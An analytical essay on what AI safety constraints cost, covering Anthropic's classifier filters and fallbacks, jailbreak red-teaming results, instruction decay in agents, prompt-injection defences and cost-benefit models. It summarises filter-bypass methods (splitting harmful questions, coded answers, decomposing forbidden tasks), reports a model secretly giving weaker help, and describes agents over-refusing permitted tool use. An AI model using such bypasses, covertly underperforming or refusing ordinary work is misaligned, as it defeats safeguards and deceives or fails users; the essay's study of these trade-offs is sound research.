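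The effect on scores depended on what happened to the flagged tasks. Anthropic's own apps sent them to Opus 4.8 automatically, but the API (the interface for developers' programs) refused them by default. Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored Fable 5 both with the fallback to Opus 4.8 and with refusals counted as failures. Without the fallback, the score on the company's overall index fell only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent, but the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18 to 55.56 percent.

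The 37.6-point difference on GPQA Diamond is the share of questions that the filter flagged and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so the filter flagged at least 37.6% of the questions. With the fallback on, the filter lowered the score by at most 6.8 points, because the maximum score is 100. Refusals therefore lowered the score on this test many times more than fallbacks did.

Agents' Last Exam allows a rough estimate of how much the fallback alone lowers scores. On the tasks that Fable 5 handled without the fallback, it passed 22.8 percent, compared with 23.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8 percent for Opus 4.8. When the testers added the rerouted tasks, Fable 5's score fell to 22.0 percent, while GPT-5.5's rose to 24.0 percent. The rerouted tasks were apparently no harder than the rest, so the fallback probably lowered Fable 5's score by about 1 point.

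The rerouted tasks had a pass rate of 17.6 percent, and the three pass rates for Fable 5 are consistent only if the filter rerouted about 15 percent of tasks. If rerouting lowered the pass rate on those tasks by the 7 points that separate Fable 5 from Opus 4.8, the formula gives a loss of about 1 point. It gives a higher figure, 2.5 points, if the filter rerouted 35 percent of tasks, but the 35 percent may count something else, such as every task with at least one flag.

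Testers could measure these losses only if they knew when the filter had acted. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded each switch of model in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs. *Behold Mythos!*, an earlier article in *The Batch*, reports that Fable 5 originally gave deliberately weaker help with requests about building frontier AI models, without telling users. After strong criticism from developers and researchers, Anthropic replaced this with a visible refusal or fallback. Users cannot observe $q$ when a limit is hidden, so anyone working near the restricted topic has reason to doubt every answer. Making the limit visible, however, also tells attackers which requests to rephrase.

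The formula does not account for the effects of data retention. Anthropic required users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluations because it would have had to hand over its private questions.

### How filtering became cheaper

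Fable 5's filters descend from Anthropic's 2025 constitutional classifiers, named after a "constitution" of written rules about what the model may help with. The rules might allow help with chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons. Anthropic used the rules to generate artificial examples of permitted and forbidden exchanges, then trained one classifier to check requests and another to check answers.

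In Anthropic's automated tests, 86 percent of jailbreak attempts succeeded against a model without these classifiers and 4.4 percent with them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this first generation increased computation by 23.7 percent and raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. The original announcement described the increase in refusals as not statistically significant.

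Attackers found two ways around these classifiers. They could scatter pieces of a harmful question through a long, harmless text and have the model reassemble them. They could also have the model answer in code, for example by calling dangerous chemicals food flavourings, so that the answer seemed harmless when a classifier checked it without the request. These attacks also made the model less useful to the attacker. In one test, two attacks of this kind lowered Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond from 74.2 percent to 32.3 and 49 percent.

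Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how Anthropic closed these gaps and then reduced the cost in three steps:

1. They replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the request. It was harder to fool but cost about 50 percent more to run.
2. They put a cheaper classifier in front of it. This first stage checks everything and passes on only the suspicious exchanges, about 10 percent of traffic, to the more accurate second stage.
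3. They used a linear probe as the first stage. A probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers that the main model computes anyway while it writes its answer, so it needs hardly any extra computation. The second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier.

The first stage can raise many false alarms because it does not refuse anything. In the second design, it used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second stage. If the first stage uses 1 unit per exchange, the second uses 3, and 10 of every 100 exchanges reach the second stage, then checking 100 exchanges takes $100 + 10 \times 3 = 130$ units instead of 300. The first stage accounts for 77 percent of that total, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report, so replacing it with a probe that needs almost no compute saved a lot. Newer models and better software also reduced compute, and the updated second-stage classifier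 by itself used a third as much as the old exchange classifier.

To test robustness, Anthropic paid people to attack each system with eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them. The table sets the computing cost of the first generation at 100:

| Design | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries |
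|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 |
| Two stages | 28 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Two stages with probes | under 4 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 |

The evidence for lower cost is much stronger than the evidence for better robustness, because the attackers found so few vulnerabilities. If the first generation and the exchange classifier were equally robust, a difference at least this large in favour of the exchange classifier would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The three newer designs together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, a result that would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time if they were no more robust than the first generation. But the questions and the payments also changed between some of the tests. Experts outside the paid programme later used considerable effort and automated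 tools to break the two-stage design without probes on a wide range of questions.

Anthropic says the final system adds about 1 percent to computing costs. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05 percent of exchanges, compared with 0.38 percent for the original system. Part of that drop may come from the choice of threshold. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the original system for their tests, they set its threshold to refuse 0.1 percent of a public collection of conversations.

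Fable 5 used filters of the same general type but flagged up to 5 percent of sessions. Sessions contain several exchanges, which explains some of the difference. Scope probably explains more of it. The 2026 system screened for requests for help with weapons, while Fable 5's filters stopped most requests about biology and chemistry of any kind.

### Why training the model does not reduce false blocks

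More training can make a model better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, but the filter operates separately. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without the production filters on harmless requests about sensitive subjects. The model refused none of them through the API and 0.34 percent with the standard instructions of Anthropic's chat service, which left almost no room for improvement. The production filters still blocked some harmless work.

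Training can increase the performance lost to the filter. If the main model in the earlier example improves from 80 to 90 percent while the fallback stays at 60, each flagged task loses 30 points instead of 20, and the average loss across all tasks rises from 0.8 to 1.2 points. A more capable model can also do more damage if someone misuses it, so the developer may flag more requests. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wide safety margin for this reason.

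By August 2026, Fable 5's filter was rerouting flagged biology requests to the newer Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic chose because it remained weaker in advanced biology. But Opus 5 scored 52.3 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, more than even Mythos 5, so on some tasks rerouted users may have received better answers than Fable 5 would have given.

Probes are a partial exception, because they read the main model's internal state. Training changes that state, so the developer would probably have to retrain the probe, and its error rate could rise or fall.

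Developers can reduce false blocks by improving the classifier or narrowing its rules. A more accurate classifier can flag fewer harmless requests without missing more harmful ones, and narrower rules give it fewer topics to flag. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update that did both. The company added detailed exemptions for benign uses, such as interpreting lab results, to the classifier's constitution and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent, with no change to Fable 5 itself.

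If biology had caused fallbacks on 3 percent of tasks, and each fallback had lost 20 points, this would have reduced the average loss from 0.6 to 0.09 points. But the benefit went mainly to students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. The filter still flagged virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

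Making a filter stricter can also increase false blocks. Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government imposed export controls on it, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the filter and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that much weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a stricter classifier. The new classifier stopped the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

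With Fable 5.1, Anthropic relaxed the cybersecurity rules again. Users may now look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to use. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 wrongly blocks fewer requests than Fable 5 did at launch, but still more than Opus 5.

Narrower rules block fewer requests, which leaves attackers more allowed requests to combine. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's filters, spent about 74 hours trying. In ten sessions, its testers split a forbidden task into small requests that the rules allow, such as fixing a flaw or explaining how a type of flaw works. Four of these sessions produced a working exploit, but each time a weaker model had to supply the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done as well without Fable 5.1.

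Anthropic also lets biologists and security specialists who pass its checks use versions with fewer restrictions in their own field. This lowers $q$ for the people who would otherwise lose the most. The filter stays strict for everyone else, including legitimate researchers who have not been through the checks, and safety depends on how well Anthropic vets those who have.

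## Rules, checks and approval steps inside an agent's work

An agent may read files, send messages and change records over dozens of steps, and a safety rule can affect any of them, whereas a request filter checks only what users ask and what the model answers. Even when the task remains possible, a rule can lower performance by using up the agent's steps, time or attention.

### How a rule reaches an agent

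The simplest way to constrain an agent is to write the rule into its context, the text that the model reads before each step. A longer context makes every step more expensive, and the agent may take extra steps to comply. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) measured these effects in four coding agents given instruction files about the software they were working on. Files written by a language model raised the cost per task by 20 to 23 percent and added two to four steps on average, with no significant change in the success rate. Files written by developers, which averaged 641 words, also raised costs, and the small improvement in success could be due to chance. These files mostly describe a project and its conventions rather than prohibit actions, so the figures show the effect of instructions in general.

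A written rule can also stop working during a long task. When the context fills up, many agents replace its older parts with a summary, a step called compaction. *Governance Decay* (2026) gave seven models a company rule, then enough harmless work to trigger compaction, and then a request that broke the rule. Compaction raised violations of a ban on emailing outside the company by 62 percentage points. Rules against things the models already refuse to do held up much better.

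Agents can stop obeying prohibitions even without compaction. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73 percent of the time at the fifth turn of a conversation and 20 percent at the 25th. It always followed an instruction to include a five-digit incident number. An agent that stops following a rule performs like an agent without one, so a performance gap between the two that narrows during a long session may only mean that the rule has stopped working.

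Software outside the model can enforce a rule more firmly. An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as "send this email". *Progent* (2025) describes a system that restricts these calls and can have a language model adjust the restrictions during the task. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), users can allow or forbid a call under stated conditions and specify what happens if it is blocked. The rules don't cover harmful text in the agent's answers, and people easily make mistakes when writing the rules. Each blocked call also uses a step. If an agent needs eight steps and is allowed ten, it fails after three blocked calls.

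A required check adds work even when it blocks nothing. The agent may have to reread a record it has just changed, or wait while a second model reviews its plan. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) covers 41 defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. It found that 33 of them require extra computation and 18 rely heavily on another language model.

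Human approval mainly adds time. Suppose an agent works for 30 minutes on a task and stops five times for approval, waiting six minutes each time. The task then takes an hour. If a better model does the work in 10 minutes with the same waits, the task takes 40 minutes. Approval now quadruples the total time instead of doubling it, although the delay is still 30 minutes. The delay would shrink only if the agent proposed fewer steps that need approval or people answered faster. The survey treats human intervention as a burden and raises the question of how far users are willing and able to provide it, but does not measure waiting times.

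### Whether a permitted solution existed

A task that a rule makes impossible adds to the permanent gap, while a permitted solution that the agent misses adds to the learning gap. The 2025 grid-world study by Potham separates these cases by design. Six language models had to reach a green square on a small grid, with or without one of three rules:

| Rule | Scenarios with no permitted solution | Scenarios with a permitted solution |
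|---|---|---|
| Never step on red floor | Red tiles surround the goal, or form the only bridge to it | A clear detour leads round the red tiles, or the red tiles are only a shortcut |
| Never pick up the blue key | The agent needs the blue key to reach the goal | A yellow key opens another door, or the blue key is only a distraction |
| Pick up the yellow ball before opening any door | The ball is behind a door | The agent can reach the ball without opening a door |

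Each rule had two scenarios of each kind. Each model attempted all 12 scenarios ten times with the rule and ten times without it, which makes 1,440 episodes.

The largest reported drop in success was in the scenario with a clear detour around the red tiles. The models reached the goal in 80 percent of attempts without the rule and 14 percent with it. (Each figure should cover 60 attempts, but no whole number of successes out of 60 rounds to 14 percent, so the average may exclude some attempts.) Because a safe path existed, the permanent gap was zero, and the whole 66-point drop came from agents failing to find or follow that path.

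Potham suggests that the rule imposes a cognitive load and that the agents seem to rebuild their plans from scratch, often without success. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but a follow-up could do so by replacing the red tiles with walls and removing the rule. The agents would need the same detour, so if they still failed, their difficulty would be in finding a path, not in obeying an instruction.

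Following a rule and finding a solution it permits turned out to be different skills. Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking obeyed the rules in 97 percent of its attempts, but its success rate fell from over 80 percent to 20 percent in scenarios where a permitted solution existed. OpenAI's o4 mini always obeyed the rules and succeeded in 40 percent of those scenarios.

Models sometimes obeyed a rule only because they lacked the skill to break it. Llama 4 Scout left the blue key alone in 95 percent of attempts, compared with 30 percent for Llama 4 Maverick, but Scout generally couldn't pick anything up. All six models obeyed the rule about the yellow ball every time. Potham thinks the rule's positive wording may have helped, which would fit the finding that prohibitions fade faster than positive instructions. But an agent can also obey this rule by never opening a door.

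In the six scenarios without a permitted solution, the best an agent could do was end its turn, which the instructions allowed if it found it could not complete the task. This counts as a failure in the success rate, just as wandering until time runs out does. The difference matters for a real agent, because a person who learns early that a rule blocks the task can change the rule or take over.

A rule sometimes made agents more efficient. In the scenario where the blue key was a distraction, successful runs took fewer extra steps with the rule because it kept agents from pursuing the key. The study uses tiny grids and older, mostly small models, so its percentages are weak evidence about current agents. But other experimenters could use its way of dividing tasks, which most studies of rules for agents lack.

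### Long procedures and short reminders

Johnson and Naimi's healthcare experiment, described earlier, also covered weaker models and shorter instructions. In CHI-Bench, the agent handles a patient's case through 20 simulated applications, guided by a handbook of 1,290 documents. A case counts as solved only if the final records pass every required check. The 5,200-character procedure set out how the agent should organise the work and listed nine kinds of decision it must not make alone, such as legal commitments and security exceptions.

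Weaker models gained nothing reliable from it. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had an average score of 0.330 without the procedure and 0.333 with it, over 73 tasks. Many of the open models' failures had a simple cause: the agent changed a record, never checked that the system had saved the change, and moved on. Johnson and Naimi therefore also tried a single sentence that told the agent to re-read everything it had written to the records. With Alibaba's Qwen3.6 (35 billion parameters), they got these results on 20 cases:

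| Added instructions | Average score (0 to 1) | Cases solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.431 | 2 |
| One sentence on checking changes | 0.590 | 4 |
| Procedure shortened to about 1,200 characters | 0.478 | 2 |
| Full procedure | 0.393 | 1 |

Two more solved cases could easily be luck, since a statistical test of the one-sentence version gave a p-value of about 0.75. The order of the results does fit the researchers' hypothesis that a long procedure competes with the task for a limited model's attention.

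Results for stronger models varied. This table shows the share of prior-authorisation cases solved in one attempt:

| Model | Without the procedure | With the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 32% |
| Kimi 2.7-code | 12% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 20% | 16% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 24% | 16% |

Each model attempted 25 cases, so one case changes its score by 4 percentage points. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.8 runs from 12 to 43 percent without the procedure and from 23 to 59 percent with it. In a second run, Opus 4.8 again scored 16 points higher with the procedure, though both scores were lower than in the first run. Some early gains disappeared in larger samples. With the procedure, Opus 4.8 solved four of six care-management cases instead of two, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of 24 instead of six.

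The wording of the procedure could also cause mistakes. It told the agent to bring every case to its correct final status, and in some cases a tool recommended submitting a request that the agent should have held back. The researchers rewrote one paragraph so that denying, waiting and escalating also counted as complete outcomes, and the score on one case that the agent had kept failing rose from 0 to 1. Just giving the agent permission to override the tool had not helped.

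Most of the procedure is guidance on how to do the work, and the score doesn't show whether the procedure's nine restrictions prevented any damage. The framework behind the procedure also includes human approval and rules enforced by software, but the experiment used neither.

### When a check starts to block the work

A review step can add more work than the review itself, because an agent whose plan is rejected has to try again. *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (Fei, Guo and Xiao, 2026) describes several copies of a language model that divide up a task in ways that imitate historical governments. In one design, modeled on China's Tang dynasty, a planner sends its plan to a reviewer, which either passes it to six agents to carry out or sends it back for revision.

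With MiniMax M2.5, this design was the best of the seven tested and succeeded on 88.2 percent of tasks, compared with 31.1 percent for a single agent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash it was the worst, at 27.2 percent compared with 63.8 percent for a single agent. The design both adds review and divides the work among agents. A design with five agents and no review reached 79.5 percent with MiniMax, so most of the improvement with that model may have come from dividing the work.

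The effect of a review step depends on how often the agent's plans pass. If 90 percent pass, the agent needs 1.1 plans per task on average. If only 20 percent pass, it needs an average of five, and with a limit of five plans it fails on about a third of its tasks ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). Review should therefore require fewer extra plans and cause fewer failures as an agent improves, provided that the reviewer doesn't become stricter.

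In *When the Governor Becomes the Disturbance*, Ziegler (2026) studied a check whose side effects cause failures. An agent has to find a file and use it to answer a question, but its instructions give a wrong name or location for the file. A supervising program, the governor, steers the agent towards searching the folders and blocks it from repeating an action that has failed. In the main experiment, the agent was a hand-written program, not a language model, and it chose actions at random according to set weights. Ziegler ran it 2,000 times on each of eight tasks.

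A version of this agent that tends to repeat failed actions succeeded in 31 percent of runs without the governor and 88 percent with it. The governor helped because most of the actions it blocked were useless.

Ziegler then made the governor's interventions harmful. Whenever the governor became stricter, the agent's next action could fail for no other reason, with probability

$$p = \min(1,\ \alpha\,(\Delta g)^2)$$

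Here $\Delta g$ is the increase in strictness on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets how harmful interventions are. The first failed action raises strictness from 0 to 0.75. With $\alpha = 1$, that intervention causes another failure 56 percent of the time, and with $\alpha = 2$ it always does. The governor records the artificial failure like any other and may then block the correct action for the rest of the run. With $\alpha = 2$, success fell to 19 percent, lower than with no governor.

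A more lenient governor recovered part of the loss, raising success to 40 percent. It kept a running estimate of how often its interventions caused failures and intervened less when the estimate was high. A governor that intervened about as often, but at random, reached 30 percent, so the timing of interventions mattered as well as their number.

Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a similar pattern in 576 runs on six tasks. Its success fell from 83 to 33 percent as the interventions became more harmful, and the best lenient setting brought it back to 75 percent. Ziegler did not run Gemini without a governor, so these runs don't show whether the harmful governor was worse than none.

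The experimenter imposed all the failures caused by interventions, and the lenient governor had information identifying them. The study therefore shows what would happen if checks had such side effects, but not how often real checks do. It also identifies the risk that a permanent block can keep a tool off limits after the tool has recovered from a single failure, such as a network fault. A limited number of retries might prevent this, but Ziegler leaves that remedy for later work.

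### Defences against prompt injection

Rules against prompt injection have clearer safety benefits, because researchers can count successful attacks as well as completed tasks. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measures both on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks in office software, banking, travel and workplace chat.

The comparison covers two sets of rules, both enforced by software outside the model. Under the first, from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), the software labels data by how trustworthy and how confidential they are, and passes the labels on to anything the agent derives from them. It might then refuse a bank transfer because the account number came from an untrusted email. Under the second, the software bases its decisions on where the data came from, known as their provenance.

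| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in defence only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Provenance rules | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |
| Information-flow rules | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |

The provenance rules stopped more than 90% of the attacks that had previously succeeded, but lowered task success by 21 points when there was no attack. Under attack, they lowered it by only 9 points, because attacks also disrupted the comparison agent, which had only the built-in defence.

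The information-flow rules gave almost the same protection but lowered task success by 50.5 points, so more than half of that loss was unnecessary for that level of safety. For a company choosing between the two, how precise the rules are matters more than whether it has rules at all.

Part of the remaining 21 points may be unavoidable. Some tasks require the agent to act on outside material, such as instructions in a colleague's message, and a rule against this makes them impossible. The survey of 41 defences reports that most cannot support such tasks. In the coding experiment described earlier, Davidovich and colleagues checked which tasks could still be solved under their restrictions. The same check here would show how much of the loss comes from the rules and how much from agents giving up after a refusal.

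A filter can lower a strong model's performance too. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested a filter called PIGuard with DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a recent model. The model solved 89.5 percent of tasks with no defence or attack present, and 54.4 percent with the filter. If a filter mistakes harmless material for an attack, even a capable agent may never get what it needs for the task.

### Rules for groups of agents

Some rules apply to a whole market or platform where agents deal with each other. Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated such a system with scripted agents, some honest and some deceptive or hostile. The simulation estimates the probability that each interaction was beneficial, which the researchers call a soft label, instead of classifying it as simply good or bad. They measure harm as the average probability that an accepted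 interaction was harmful, and welfare as the agents' combined payoff.

Several rules lowered welfare without reducing harm. As a tax on each interaction rose from 0 to 30 percent, welfare fell from 136 to 72, while harm rose slightly from 0.294 to 0.313. Random audits hardly changed welfare or harm. One rule, which suspends an agent whose recent interactions look too harmful, did show a trade-off. Lowering its threshold from 0.65 to 0.35 cut harm by 8 percent and welfare by 26 percent. Lowering it further to 0.20 made both worse.

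Charging agents for the harm that their dealings cause to others reduced welfare the most, from 262 with no charge to −67 with a full charge, while harm stayed at 0.315 at every setting. Much of this drop is an accounting effect, because the welfare figure excluded the harm to outsiders until agents were charged for it. If both parties to an interaction are charged in full, the payoff formulas subtract the same harm twice.

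The paper's headline figure, a 40 percent loss of welfare under strict rules, is weaker evidence than these sweeps. It compares a market of five agents with a market of seven that includes another opportunist and a hostile agent. The payoffs also differ, so the rules alone can't explain the difference in welfare.

The scripted agents also could not change their behaviour in response to a rule. Taxes and charges are meant to give agents a reason to act differently, so a simulation without learning leaves out their main benefit but keeps their drawbacks. In a companion experiment, Aiersilan and Savitt combined the full charge with a standard, adjusted over time, for accepting interactions. Measured harm fell by 34 percent, and welfare recovered substantially.

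### Whether the loss shrinks in better-trained agents

Almost none of the agents in these experiments learned during the test, so the results mostly can't show whether the effect of a constraint changes with training. Comparing older and newer models under the same rules is a rough substitute. In the one such pair in the prior-authorisation results, the long procedure lowered Kimi 2.6's success rate by 8 points and raised Kimi 2.7-code's by 20. This is weak evidence that training turns a loss into a gain. The 8-point loss amounts to only two cases, and the newer model was not simply a more capable version of the older one, since it solved only half as many cases without the procedure.

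Johnson and Naimi also tested Claude Opus 5, the successor to Opus 4.8. With more detailed instructions written for each case, it solved 72 percent of prior-authorisation cases, compared with 68 percent for Opus 4.8. The difference is one case out of 25 and could come from better general ability, better use of the instructions or chance. They did not run Opus 5 without instructions, so the gap between its performance with and without them is unknown.

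Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, compared agents before and after training on a safety rule. They took small open models and versions of them that other researchers' methods had trained to ignore injected instructions. One method, StruQ, teaches the model to treat marked-off data differently from instructions. The other, SecAlign, uses DPO to make safe answers more likely than answers that obey the attacker. The agents had ten steps for each of 97 AgentDojo tasks, and this table shows the share of tasks that they finished in time:

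| Model | No defence training | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 86.6% | 80.4% | 63.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.5% | 14.4% | 1.0% |

An agent can finish in time without solving the task, so the figures may understate or overstate the loss in real success. In 46 to 47 percent of tasks, the SecAlign versions refused to use their tools at the first step, before they had read any outside data. They had learned to refuse too broadly. When the software let them try again, they refused again, and many tasks ran out of steps. The tool results also contained random attack-like phrases, which could have set off further refusals once the models read them.

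Meta's version of SecAlign finished 85.6 percent of tasks, 1 point below the untrained Llama model, but Meta built it on Llama-3.1-8B, while the comparison model is the older Llama-3-8B. Even so, the large difference between Meta's version and the earlier SecAlign suggests that the loss depends heavily on how developers train the model. Li and Zhao tested only finished models, so they could not show whether the loss grew or shrank during training.

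These defences trained models to reject attacks, using pairs of harmless and malicious examples. The agents did not practise long tasks with the rule in force, which could have taught them to find permitted alternatives when the rule blocked an action. In the skill-library experiment by Chen, Yi and colleagues, described earlier, an agent did practise under the rules and improved a great deal. But no second agent practised without the rules, so the experiment doesn't show whether practice lets an agent under rules perform as well as one without them.

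## Weighing the overhead against the harm avoided

A developer should adopt a constraint when the expected harm it prevents outweighs the lost performance, added computing power, delay and staff time. Expected harm is the sum of the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. The comparison has to cover a stated period, because the performance lost to the constraint can shrink or grow during training even if the danger stays the same.

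### A six-month example

Suppose an agent without a safety constraint produces work worth 100 a month and has a 1 percent chance each month of causing a loss of 1,000. A constraint cuts that chance to 0.2 percent, which reduces expected harm by 8 a month, or 48 over six months. The constraint also lowers the agent's output by 10 percent in the first month.

The gap then depends on how well the agent learns to work under the constraint. It might shrink toward 2 percent, with the remaining distance halving each month, or it might stay at 10 percent. The table shows harm-adjusted performance, the value of the agent's work minus the expected harm it does. For the ungoverned agent, this is 100 − 10 = 90 every month.

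| Month | Falling gap | Ungoverned | Governed, falling gap | Governed, constant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90 | 88 | 88 |
| 2 | 6% | 90 | 92 | 88 |
| 3 | 4% | 90 | 94 | 88 |
| 4 | 3% | 90 | 95 | 88 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 90 | 95.5 | 88 |
| 6 | 2.25% | 90 | 95.75 | 88 |
| Total | | 540 | 560.25 | 528 |

If the gap falls, the constraint reduces output by 27.75 and avoids 48 in expected harm, for a net gain of 20.25. If the gap stays constant, the constraint reduces output by 60, for a net loss of 12. Even a perfect constraint would only break even in that case, because the ungoverned agent's expected harm over six months is also 60.

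A developer who compared only output would reject the constraint on either path, because the governed agent produces less every month. So would one who compared harm-adjusted performance but stopped after one month.

The constraint prevents harm of 8 a month, so over a long period its benefit exceeds the lost performance if the gap settles below 8 percent. For the total benefit to exceed the total loss within six months, with the same halving each month, the gap must be heading for about 7 percent or less. Early measurements often can't determine where the gap will settle, as the discussion of curve fitting showed.

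The example leaves out staff time, computing power and delay, which together must cost less than 20.25 for the constraint to be worthwhile. If preparing the constraint delays the agent's launch by a week, the developer loses about 21 of harm-adjusted output, which alone exceeds that limit.

### How strict to be

Constraints usually come in degrees, so the developer also has to choose how strict to be. With invented monthly figures:

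| Strictness | Lost output | Expected harm | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Light | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Medium | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Strict | 8 | 1 | 9 |

The medium constraint is the best choice, because moving from medium to strict lowers task performance by 5 more and prevents only 1 more unit of harm. The strict version is still better than no constraint, since it lowers performance by 8 and prevents 9 units of harm. A constraint is worth tightening as long as the next step prevents more harm than it loses in performance. For the delivery robot, whose shadow price was 15 per accident, the town should tighten the accident budget if an accident does more than 15 units of harm.

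The same reasoning applies to adding one safeguard to another. If the expected harm is 10 and a filter stops 80 percent of it, 2 is left. A second, equally effective filter that fails independently of the first prevents 1.6 more, compared with the 8 it would prevent alone. If both filters miss the same attacks, the second prevents nothing. A developer who counts 8 for each filter will add too many.

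### When the developer doesn't know the path or the protection

If the falling and constant gaps are equally likely, keeping the constraint for all six months costs 43.9 on average and prevents 48 in harm, a gain of about 4. The developer can do better by reviewing the decision after two months, when a falling gap would be 6 percent and a constant one 10 percent. Dropping the constraint if the gap is still 10 percent cuts the loss in that case from 12 to 4 and raises the average gain to about 8. This works only if the developer can tell a 6 percent gap from a 10 percent one, which requires enough runs of both agents.

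The constraint might also fail to protect anyone. If it either works as described or prevents no harm, on the falling path it needs at least a 58 percent chance of working to justify its overhead. At 50 percent, the developer should reject it. But a perfect test before launch would be worth about 10, because the developer could then adopt the constraint only if it works.

Six months of ordinary operation without a loss is weak evidence that a safeguard works, because the agent would have a 94 percent chance of the same result without any constraint. To show with 95 percent confidence that the monthly risk is below 0.2 percent, the developer needs about 1,500 agent-months without a loss. Many copies of an agent can collect that experience quickly, but they may all share a flaw that only an unusual situation triggers. Deliberate attacks find flaws faster, but they don't measure how often the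 agent will fail.

Counting incidents is misleading when losses vary in size. If 90 percent of incidents cause a loss of 100, 9 percent a loss of 1,000 and 1 percent a loss of 82,000, the average loss is still 1,000, but 82 percent of the expected harm comes from one incident in a hundred. A constraint that prevents every small and medium incident would then reduce the number of incidents by 99 percent but the expected harm by only 18 percent.

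### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

The economists Arrow and Fisher analysed irreversible decisions in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and the OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains their idea with a forest that its owner could clear for farming. The owner knows what the farm would earn but not what the forest is worth. Comparing the farm's earnings with the forest's expected value today ignores the option of keeping the forest and deciding once its value is clearer. The quasi-option value is the extra expected benefit of being able to wait and learn.

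An AI developer faces a similar choice when deciding whether to publish a model's weights, because the developer can't take them back once people have copied them. Suppose publishing earns 30 in the first three months and 100 afterwards, with a 40 percent chance that the model leads to harm of 250. Publishing now is worth $130 - 0.4 \times 250 = 30$, so it passes the basic test. But if three months of testing would show whether the model is harmful, the developer can give up the first 30 and publish only if the model is harmless. Waiting is worth $0.6 \times 100 = 60$, so the quasi-option value is $60 - 30 = 30$.

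Waiting would be worse than launching at once if the developer could undo the launch. Suppose the developer instead offers the model as an online service, and 50 of the harm would occur in the first three months. The best plan is to launch at once and shut the service down if it proves harmful, which is worth 30 − 20 + 60 = 70. Waiting is also pointless if the tests reveal nothing, since the developer loses the first 30.

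Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whatever the decision-maker chose. That assumption often fails for safety constraints. A developer learns how large the performance gap will become mainly by training an agent under the constraint, so postponing the constraint reveals little about the gap.

Costs can be irreversible too. In the OECD's example of climate policy, acting early may commit money that can't be recovered, while delay allows lasting damage. For AI, the balance depends on where the constraint acts. A filter around a finished model is easy to loosen, as Anthropic did with its biology filter, so starting strict and relaxing later risks little. A constraint built into pretraining is much harder to reverse because removing it could require another expensive training run.

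The value of waiting may matter less than other uncertainties. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica, which found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forest is worth to people elsewhere. An AI developer with limited time might likewise gain more from estimating the harm better than from estimating the value of waiting.

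### Expected value and catastrophes

Expected value is a natural test for losses that are frequent and small enough to average out, but it is less convincing for a catastrophe that could kill many people or that society could not recover from.

Whether a safety constraint is worth its overhead can depend on a probability nobody can measure. Suppose an agent might cause a loss of 10 trillion. If the monthly chance is one in a billion, the expected harm is 10,000 a month, which would justify shutting down an agent that earns 100 a month. If the chance is one in a trillion, the expected harm is 10 a month and the agent could keep running. No test can distinguish these probabilities, and someone could justify almost any restriction by imagining a large enough loss.

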